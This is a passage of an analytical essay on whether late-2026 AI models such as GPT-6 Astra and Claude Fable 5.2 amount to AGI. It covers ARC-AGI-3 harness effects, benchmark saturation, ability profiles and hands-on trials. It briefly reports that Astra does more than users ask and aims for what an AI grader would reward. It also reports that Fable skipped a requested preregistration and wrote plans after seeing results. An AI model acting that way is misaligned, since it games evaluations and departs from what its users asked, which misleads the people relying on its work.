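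AI models did very badly at first. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led at launch with 0.50%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. Alberto thought that if the trend continued, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, meaning the best systems would score so near the maximum that it would no longer separate them. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and Astra arrived six weeks later.

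### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results, shown here with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
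|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harnesses differ in what the model still has available when it makes its next move. OpenAI described how the Standard harness works:

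1. The harness sends the model the current picture of the game, along with the record of earlier turns.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that ends with its chosen action. It can put notes to itself in the reply.
3. The harness carries out the action and keeps the reply, but throws away the private reasoning.
4. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

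A model in this harness has access to its recent actions, but not to the reasoning behind them unless it wrote that down. It also loses the early part of the game over time, because the record can hold at most about 42 pictures, assuming each of a picture's 4,096 cells takes up one character. A lesson from the first few moves stays in the record only if the model keeps copying it into new replies.

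The Provider Adapter harness changes the last two steps. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, it summarizes older material (called compaction) instead of deleting it. OpenAI found that with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol no longer had to work out the game from scratch on every turn, used less reasoning before each action, and followed its plans more consistently.

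The scores of 99.9% and 62.7% differ by about 37 points, but they come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. The scoring rule may widen the gap, since a model that has lost information about what a key does must use more actions to recover it.

Two other results in the table help explain the gap. On the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low effort than with none, plausibly because a model with private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps. But with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7%, 61 points more than on the Standard harness. If that run had little private reasoning to preserve, the better handling of old messages must account for most of the improvement. ARC Prize changed both settings together, so how much each contributed cannot be determined from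 its table.

Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This widely quoted result also comes from the Provider Adapter harness, in the max-effort run that scored 98.6%. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that the best models either miss how a game works or understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games the models won.

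OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so both the model and the harness changed. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without this caveat. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, still an eightfold increase in a couple of months.

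OpenAI had already measured how much the harness affected Sol's score. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction. The public and semi-private games differ in difficulty, so subtracting 38.3% from 99.9% would not show how much better Astra is. But it seems clear that a good part of the apparent 92-point improvement did not come from the new model.

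### Which score belongs to "the system"?

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve these games with the Standard harness. It has good reason to distrust software that helps a model. Before launch, it tested a harness built by researchers at Duke University. On one game, this harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize concludes that such scores partly measure the human intelligence that went into the harness.

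If any combination of model and software counts, the public games were solved before Astra came out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a 100% score on them, dated 29 July, for a custom-built agent called Tycho, though ARC Prize does not normally verify entries there. People did not announce AGI after this result, and they were right not to, since Tycho's makers had built it around these games.

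The Provider Adapter is different, however. Quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet responded to OpenAI's results for Sol by ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for the benchmark. Preserved reasoning and compaction qualify, because OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Chollet acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

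The comparison with humans may also be unfair to the model. ARC Prize states in its testing policy that it tries to give humans and AI systems exactly the same procedure. But none of the human testers had their thoughts wiped after each move and had to continue from their notes alone. People would presumably do worse under those conditions, and nobody would take that as evidence that they lacked general intelligence. The best argument for the 99.9% figure is that any working mind includes some kind of memory, so taking it away means testing something other than the mind in question.

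ARC Prize could reply that deciding what to write down is an important skill. The instructions in the Standard harness tell the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so a resourceful model should learn to leave itself good notes. Astra did this to some extent, inventing a compact notation for each game and writing entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the player's position and what it was carrying. The rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% shows that Astra copes with this handicap far better. A person with equally good notes might have scored higher, but ARC Prize has no human scores for comparison.

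The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them alike. The Provider Adapter harness seems better for deciding whether a product people can use is AGI, since its memory features come with the product. TNW objects that an assembled system scored the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. That objection holds for a developer who connects to the model and leaves those features off, but not for someone who uses ChatGPT.

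### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in the abilities of frontier models and accepted that Astra had matched and surpassed people by the benchmark's own measure of efficiency. But ARC Prize also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said that the evidence for AGI was lacking.

Its main reason is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can learn what a key does there by pressing it once. Each level also has a fixed goal that somebody can reach. Ordinary work is seldom like that. If a manager asks two employees to stay late, one may agree and the other may resign, and no final result confirms that the manager has run the department well. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom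 adapter* (Buntz, 2026) contrasts the result with a trial in which AI agents spent six days on open-ended research. The agents produced complete papers but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected the work.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI also requires human efficiency, which could cover many resources, but the benchmark counts only actions. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. The price of computing could fall quickly, so this gap is a poor argument against AGI in the long run, but it means Astra has matched human efficiency only in the number of actions it takes.

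Chollet's warning about skill gained through practice may also apply here. ARC Prize published the ARC-AGI-3 format in March, so developers could have trained later models on many similar games without seeing the private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5 and cites Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though it cannot show what Anthropic did.

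The same could be true of Astra. OpenAI says its harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement does not cover the training data. ARC Prize tried to guard against practice by making the private games unlike the public ones.

### Have the goalposts moved?

ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in a series. In both ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. Models now score close to the maximum on both. ARC Prize's *Results* covers the new models of October and November 2026. In the table below, the figures for Sol and for Astra on ARC-AGI-2 come from OpenAI's launch table.

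| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% (Standard) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% (Standard), 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |

ARC Prize's results table does not separate ARC-AGI-3 scores by harness, so comparing the last five models' scores with Astra's Standard score is unreliable. Even so, ARC-AGI-3 clearly no longer separates the leading models from one another, though it still separates them from smaller models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, solves most of ARC-AGI-2 but almost none of ARC-AGI-3.

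Critics complain that whenever AI passes a test of intelligence, somebody replaces the test with a harder one. ARC Prize might look like a clear example. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of its benchmark series, describes each version as addressing limitations revealed by progress on the previous one, and ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target". An examiner who writes each new exam after seeing which questions a student can answer will always be able to find some that the student gets wrong.

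ARC Prize's defence is that each test was only ever a necessary condition, which an AGI must meet but other systems might meet too. What it said in advance supports this. When it previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it wrote of the gap between human and AI learning, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*). This implies that a system that fails is not AGI, but not that a system that passes is. ARC Prize (2025) had credited AI with moving beyond memorization on ARC-AGI-1 while insisting that "AGI still needs new ideas". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

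Sol's results suggest that the new test was worth having, because it revealed a weakness that the earlier test had missed. Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but struggled with simple games that ordinary people finish in minutes, so the earlier score was not enough to show general intelligence. Some of its trouble came from the Standard harness, but even with its memory settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's own estimate for the average tester.

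ARC Prize also believes that frontier models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. It thinks the models have had so much practice with this kind of task that their scores overstate how well they would do on an unfamiliar kind. During a test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC tasks, although the prompt contained no reference to ARC or the colour code. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material.

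The rules have sometimes changed in AI's favour, too. In April, ARC Prize said that its official leaderboard would not use a harness, meaning added software beyond the plain interface. After OpenAI's objections and Astra's results, it decided to publish Provider Adapter scores alongside the Standard ones. An organisation determined to keep AI from passing would have been unlikely to do this.

The necessary-condition defence does not work for every benchmark. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The problems are at research level, and almost nobody could solve any of them. OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra on the current version, compared with 83.0% for Sol and 73.2% for Opus 5, and declared the benchmark saturated. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, it never required this ability,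 so failure would not have counted against AGI. ARC Prize's definition does require it, because the definition covers any skill a human can acquire and some mathematicians have this one. People who used to cite AI's failure at research mathematics as proof that it was not really intelligent, and who now dismiss the ability as a narrow talent, have changed their standard.

The launch-day FrontierMath scores also warrant some caution. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that five figures had changed after publication. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accuse companies of "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replies that scores routinely shift in the last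 hours before a launch. Some of the changes did favour Anthropic. Even so, Fable 5.1's score moved by nearly ten points in a day, which makes it an unreliable basis for measuring Astra's lead.

ARC Prize's next test could strengthen the charge that the goalposts for AGI keep moving. As of late November 2026, ARC Prize still listed only three versions of its test, though its policy is to release a new one roughly every year. It says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. Until now, its rule has been that a test should be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Most people could not improve an AI system, so a model that failed such a test might still be as general as an ordinary person. ARC Prize would then have to explain why AGI now required more.

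### What a test result could show

Failure on ARC-AGI-3 would be strong evidence against AGI if the model had its memory features on. An AGI should rarely fail games that members of the public can work out in a few minutes, while many less capable systems fail them. For the same reason, the scores below 1% in March were good evidence that the models of the time were not AGI, even if the harness made them look weaker than they were.

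Passing the benchmark is much weaker evidence about AGI than failing it. By mid-November, models from three companies had scored above 97%. Someone who thought in October that Astra had passed without being AGI would have no reason to change their mind when GPT-6.2 passed as well. The first pass was more informative than later ones because until then nobody knew whether a system short of AGI could do it.

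A more informative result would be a model's first score on a type of task that its developer had never seen. Suppose ARC Prize released a new set of open-ended problems after a model had finished training, and ordinary people found them easy. If an AGI had an 80% chance of reaching the human level at the first attempt and any other model had a 10% chance (both numbers are invented), success would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and would raise a 20% belief in AGI to about 67%. If the model failed and a successor succeeded six months later, the ratio would be much lower, since the developer would have had time to train the successor on similar problems.

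Who chose the harness, and when, would also matter. If ARC Prize fixed the memory settings before the test and let human testers keep their own memories, neither side could blame the setup afterwards. Even a clear success would be evidence only of the abilities that the new problems required. Someone who defines AGI as doing most jobs would still want to know whether the model could keep a customer happy or notice that a colleague had misunderstood an instruction.

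## Breadth and unevenness

Doing well on many benchmarks seems to be better evidence of generality than doing well on one, but AI companies choose what goes into their launch tables and have little reason to include abilities that their models lack. OpenAI's table for Astra, for example, covered mathematics, coding, computer use and professional work. A better check would start from a list of human abilities drawn up without AI in mind.

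### Ten abilities, one score

Psychologists already have such a list. For more than a century they have given people many mental tests and studied which scores tend to rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarizes this work, puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and many narrow ones such as spatial scanning at the bottom.

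Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, applied the theory to machines in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They took ten broad abilities from the theory and weighted each at 10%, so a system that matched a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100%. They also divided each ability into parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback. The score excludes physical skills.

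The total is simply the sum of the ten parts:

| Ability | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, composing, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
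| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
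| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each part of the score has a maximum, so superhuman skill in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. GPT-5 was exceptionally good at mathematics, but it could earn no more than ten points for it.

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, improving in seven abilities but not in the other three. Retrieval stayed at four because both models invented facts so often that they got none of the four points for accuracy. Storage stayed at zero, on tasks that include recalling a grocery list or the name of someone the system met the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard mentioned earlier in the week. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the models' condition to amnesia because the user has to explain everything again in each new conversation.

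These scores are for models that are now well out of date. In August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a rating of Astra or Fable 5.2 by the same method. Anybody could produce one, because the definition is a list of tasks that people grade by hand, but two graders may disagree. For example, current products can save notes about a user and read them later, and a grader who accepts this as long-term memory could give a model up to ten points more than one who does not.

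### What an average can hide

If system A scores 9 out of 10 on each of ten abilities, and system B scores 10 on nine of them and 0 on long-term memory storage, both total 90%. An employer might hardly notice that system A is slightly below the standard on everything, but system B would start each day without remembering anybody's name or what it had agreed to do. *A Definition of AGI* gives system B as an example of how the total can mislead, and recommends publishing the whole profile of scores.

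Hendrycks and his co-authors also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but a sum lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) would still give system A 90%, but it would give both system B and GPT-5 zero. That is too harsh, since it would also give zero to a brilliant system that scored nothing for auditory processing because it worked only in text. Neither formula distinguishes abilities that are bottlenecks for almost everything else from those that are not.

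The choice of weights affects the score less than one might expect. If storage counted for 20% and the other weights shrank in proportion, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%. If storage did not count, the score would rise to about 63%.

A more serious problem is that the list leaves out abilities that nearly every adult has equally. Psychologists found the listed abilities by studying how people differ, so their methods would largely miss those that hardly vary. A machine could easily lack these because it did not grow up as we did. For instance, nearly every adult knows without being told that a boss who asks for a report does not want every draft of it.

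### The general factor in model scores

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" in a statistical sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem unrelated. One measure of this tendency is the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. In collections of tests given to humans, it typically captures 40–60% of those differences.

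Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, repeated the calculation with AI models as the test-takers. He gathered published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. For his main analysis, he used the 19 models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which test broad knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. He scaled the scores so that each benchmark contributed equally to the total variation, and the first component accounted for 90% of it.

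Part of that figure is due to the passage of time. Later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that covers several years. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The share fell to 77%. He also compared models of similar age. The share was 92% for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% for seven released in the following six months. He attributes this drop to laboratories starting to specialize, for example in coding or in long chains of reasoning. The share was 64% for the period after that, but he had only four models and four benchmarks, which he admits is too little data to confirm that a second factor has appeared.

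Krakauer's conclusion that AI is moving towards a wider variety of abilities rather than towards AGI does not follow. He puts the human figure at 40–60%, and humans are the standard example of general intelligence. If a strong general factor were the mark of AGI, the models of 2023 would have been more general than humans. The fall from 92% to 77% moved models closer to the human range.

Krakauer also finds that once he removes the general factor, most pairs of benchmarks are negatively correlated, and he takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But his method itself produces much of this negative correlation. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the general factor, so what remains is roughly how far each score lies above or below the model's own average. Those five remainders must add up to about zero, which by itself produces an average correlation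 of around −0.25, close to the −0.24 he reports. His finding that hard science goes with competition mathematics, and coding with school arithmetic, may still reflect a real pattern.

A general factor shows whether models that score higher on one test also score higher on others, not whether the scores are high. If three models scored 10%, 20% and 30% respectively on every test, a single factor would account for all the variation in their scores, but all three would be poor at everything. The method also cannot show that an ability is missing from every model. If all models score zero on long-term memory, their scores do not vary, so they cannot be correlated with scores on other tests.

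The analysis does help in reading the table of benchmark scores released with a new model. If one number predicts most of a model's results, a strong science score adds little information once we know the model is strong in mathematics and coding.

Krakauer's correlations also suggest that it is often reasonable to assume that a model that is great on one benchmark will be great on another. This complicates a common criticism, which Marcus makes in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. He accused people who were excited by the model's mathematics while OpenAI was still testing it internally of the fallacy of composition, because they assumed that a system that is great at one kind of problem must be great at everything. His argument is stronger for work that has no answer key. He points out that developers can generate unlimited mathematics problems with guaranteed answers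 and train a model on them, but nobody can check a military strategy in this way.

Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* extends this criticism to the general factor itself. Every intelligence test consists of questions that somebody can mark, so correlations between the tests do not show that the same ability extends to problems nobody can mark. The essay claims that the ability to handle vague problems has "nothing to do" with the ability to answer clear ones. It does not establish so strong a claim, but it gives a reason to look at work that nobody can score automatically.

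### Four tasks for Fable 5.2

Anthropic let Ethan Mollick use Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch. In One Useful Thing, he describes giving it several difficult jobs from different fields, mostly with short and rather vague instructions.

**Hacking a keyboard.** Mollick owns a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, and he asked Fable to turn it into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions for this existed. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two companion apps, worked out how to control the lights and detect knob movements, and wrote six games. Everything worked on the first try. This is the clearest success of the four, partly because it is the easiest to check.

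**Launching a business.** Mollick asked Fable for a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issue. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, says the plan would have impressed him from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable estimated a 20–40% chance of success, though its plan seemed to treat missing infrastructure as easy to create. Mollick asked for a demonstration instead of a launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them enough in return. The trial therefore shows only that Fable can plan a business, not run one.

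**Rebuilding a literature course.** In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a notoriously hard course with 6,000 pages of reading at the University of Michigan. Mollick asked Fable for a version that would be fun and teach people about poetry. Fable researched all 35 major works on the list, read Auden's published scholarship and annotated the poems with his comments. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI systems, and found no major errors. However, the first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, Fable made a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident interpretations of the poems' rhythm without considering what Auden had written about them. Fable could fix each problem in minutes but did not notice any of them itself.

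**Writing a research paper.** Fable had to find an open question in entrepreneurship research, get the data and write a paper. It also had to preregister the study, which means publishing the hypothesis and methods before looking at the results. It chose to study what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, but later records of business activity did not show a comparable increase. Mollick thinks the design is clever and better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But the paper is 182 pages long. Fable answered every criticism of its drafts from other AI agents with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also never preregistered the study. It kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

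These failures led Mollick to say "Jagged AGI" rather than AGI. They are quite different from the mistakes people used to collect, such as miscounting the letters in a word. The facts about Auden were right and the website worked, but Fable failed to judge whether the result was any good for the person who had asked for it.

No score on the ten-ability scale would reveal this. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing in 2025, and a model could score 100% overall and still hand in a 182-page paper. Mollick had explicitly asked for preregistration, however, so that failure was an error rather than a matter of taste. A student who did the same would have broken a basic rule of the method.

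### Astra and the user's wishes

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, had a more extreme version of the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models on his blog thezvi, concluded that it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". In his view, it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. It tends to do more than the user asked, and to aim for whatever an AI grader would reward.

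Mowshowitz also collected other people's reactions, most of which were negative. Every, a company of about 30 people that tests models on its own work, reported that nobody there who tried the new Astra switched back to it. It wrote worse than before and stopped too early when building software. The people who liked it were often working on difficult mathematics or science. One user said it had finished a maths project he had been working on for two months with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

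On a benchmark of professional tasks, however, Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz distrusts the measure, and Astra may have learned to ask permission in formal settings like these without getting better at understanding a casual request.

Astra and Fable 5.2 had the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. If Mowshowitz's readers are right, the two models have different strengths despite their equal scores. Some of these readers work around this by giving their instructions to a Claude model and letting it pass the hard technical parts to Astra.

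### How much one tester can show

Trials like Mollick's can prove that something is possible. It was reasonable to doubt that any model could handle an undocumented keyboard until Fable did, and one success was enough to settle the question. Trials can also find weaknesses that benchmark designers never thought to test, such as a model's habit of never cutting anything from a paper.

They are much weaker evidence of reliability. Even if Fable had succeeded completely at all four tasks, a system with a success rate of only 47% would do as well about one time in twenty. The tasks were also not a random sample of intellectual work, because Mollick chose them, partly for how interesting they would be to read about, and he could write about only a few. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that enthusiasts got early access to that model and sceptics did not, which he calls good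 marketing but often misleading. Independent checks can also be expensive. Stephen Downes, who recommended the One Useful Thing post to AI sceptics, could not repeat any of the experiments because he could not afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes.

Who checks the work also matters. Mollick is well qualified to assess a business plan, but he relied partly on other AI systems to check the course, and no human, including him, has fully checked the paper. If AI systems tend to miss the same errors, a clean report from one of them is weak evidence that the work is correct.

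The biggest gap is the lack of a human comparison. Mollick is unsure whether the joyless course website shows a difference in taste, a weakness in the AI or his own failure to explain what he wanted. Clients often reject human designers' first drafts. If eight of ten professional designers given the same short request had also produced a dull course with tests, the result would not count against Fable.

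A tester who keeps the same task for years can compare models with one another. One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos* describes how Mollick had asked many models to map how far a traveller can get from a city in a given time. No model before Fable 5 had done even a halfway useful job. Fable 5 worked on the map for hours and looked up more than 2,200 flights. This is good evidence of progress between models, but it does not show how close Fable 5 is to a human cartographer.

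### Three abilities that may be missing

Developers normally freeze a model after training. It can use new information during a conversation, but the model itself does not change. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the ten-ability definition, considers this lack of lasting learning the only gap that needs a research breakthrough, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*. He expects ordinary engineering to deal with the rest, including weak vision and invented facts. He gave a 50% chance that some model would score at least 95% under the definition by the end of 2028. A model with no long-term storage cannot score more than 90%, so reaching 95% would require at least half of the points for that ability.

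Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, makes a related complaint in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He says a model has no good way to update its beliefs when it fails, and he would not call a system AGI unless it could get itself unstuck. The AI agents that kept pursuing weak hypotheses during six days of open-ended research fit his description.

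The usual answer is that models can keep notes, and Greg Brockman thinks it makes no difference whether the memory is inside the model or beside it. He seems to be right about facts, since a colleague who looks up your birthday in a diary is as useful as one who remembers it. Skills are harder to store this way. Somebody who has read excellent notes on playing the violin still cannot play it, and an experienced editor could not write down everything she has learned about when to cut a paragraph. *A Definition of AGI* also objects that long records take a lot of computation to process and do not scale to work that builds up over weeks. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that even Forrester, which calls Astra an early form of AGI, concedes that the learning it observed was limited to a single session.

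Whether this gap rules out AGI depends on the definition. A person with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation, and few people would deny that she has general intelligence. But she could not do most jobs, because they require people to improve with experience.

**Learning from little data.** Joscha Bach's main complaint is that today's models need far too much training text. Musser reports that Bach also objects to the computing power they use for even the simplest query. Once trained, though, a model can quickly learn a new game's rules or an unfamiliar keyboard. Bach could reply that it does so only because its training text included thousands of similar things. That limitation would matter a great deal at a small firm whose procedures nobody has ever written down, where a new employee learns by watching for a few weeks.

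**Originality.** Ben Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is the hardest of the three to test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review of tests researchers have proposed, includes the Lovelace Test, in which a system must produce something its designers cannot explain by its design. A language model might pass too easily, since its developers cannot trace most of its sentences to anything they designed. Judging by results is also difficult. Mollick saw real creativity in a short film that Fable made from code, including its twist ending, while Every found that Astra could not vary the strong default style of its designs. Goertzel may also be asking for more than most definitions of AGI require, since many well-educated adults never have an original idea in science or art.

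### Humans are uneven too

Chen and colleagues reply that individual people also fall short in different fields, and this reply applies to jaggedness too. Even Marcus notes that a great mathematician may struggle with writing or human relationships.

But human unevenness has limits. A mathematician who writes badly can still write a letter, and she will remember tomorrow what you told her today. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage. Human weaknesses are also easier to predict. Someone who can design a clever study almost certainly knows that 182 pages is too long for a journal, so we can trust a good researcher with the easier parts of the job. A jagged system that succeeds at the hard part may still fail at the easy part, so somebody has to check both.

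Another reply is that tools can fill the gaps. Krakauer argues that testing a model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write anything down. He thinks intelligence belongs to the combination of an individual and its tools, and that a model's tools may include other models. Hendrycks and his co-authors disagree and call such workarounds "capability contortions" that create a brittle illusion of generality.

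Both sides are right about some tools. An accountant, human or artificial, doesn't need to do long division in their head, because a calculator always gives the right answer and the accountant knows when to use it. If a combination of Claude and Astra could do everything an adult can, it would be reasonable to call the combination an AGI, but not Astra alone. Help from the user cannot count. In the Auden project, Fable's lack of taste did not spoil the result because Mollick supplied it. Mowshowitz says that Astra is very useful when people can arrange a task so that it needs no wisdom, but then they have done that part of the job themselves.

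Mollick wonders how long the jagged phase will last. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner expects AI abilities to remain extremely uneven. If she is right, there may never be a model that reaches the human level at everything at about the same time, because a system that closed its last gap would already be far beyond humans in most other ways.

### Which profiles would count

If the standard is a well-educated adult, the strongest evidence against AGI would be a score near zero on a task almost every adult can do, with the product's normal tools switched on and no human help, because an AGI would hardly ever have such a gap. A mediocre score would be weak evidence, since most adults are mediocre at many things. AGI Society found that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence had never been directly tested on Astra, and those missing scores should not change our opinion in either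 direction.

Two experiments would fill the most important gaps. One would test whether a model retains what it learns. On Monday, a trainer would teach the model an office procedure with peculiar rules and correct its mistakes. On Friday, after hundreds of unrelated conversations, the model would handle new cases without being given the corrections again. An adult given the same training would make fewer mistakes on Friday than on Monday.

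The other would test judgement by giving Fable and a group of professionals the same vague requests. Clients who did not know who had done the work would count the rounds of feedback each result needed. If Fable needed no more rounds than the professionals, critics could no longer cite its taste as a gap.

Success at either would be better evidence of AGI than another high score in mathematics. Suppose a future model scored 90% on the ten-ability scale, with zero for long-term storage, and its successor scored 98%. That eight-point gain would be much better evidence of AGI than the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

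## Leapfrogging between laboratories

Within eleven weeks of GPT-6 Astra's launch, Anthropic and Google had released models that beat it on many tests, and OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. People call it leapfrogging when rival laboratories take the lead from one another in quick succession. This matters for the AGI question because Brockman, Huang and others were reacting to a model that had just set records. If some model sets a new record every couple of months, a record is a poor sign that anything unusual has happened.

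### The autumn calendar

| Date (2026) | Model | Developer | Access or role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Its top model for coding and office work at the time |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | A limited set of organizations first, then paying users |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Its suggested choice for everyday work |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Trusted cyber defenders first, paying users in October |
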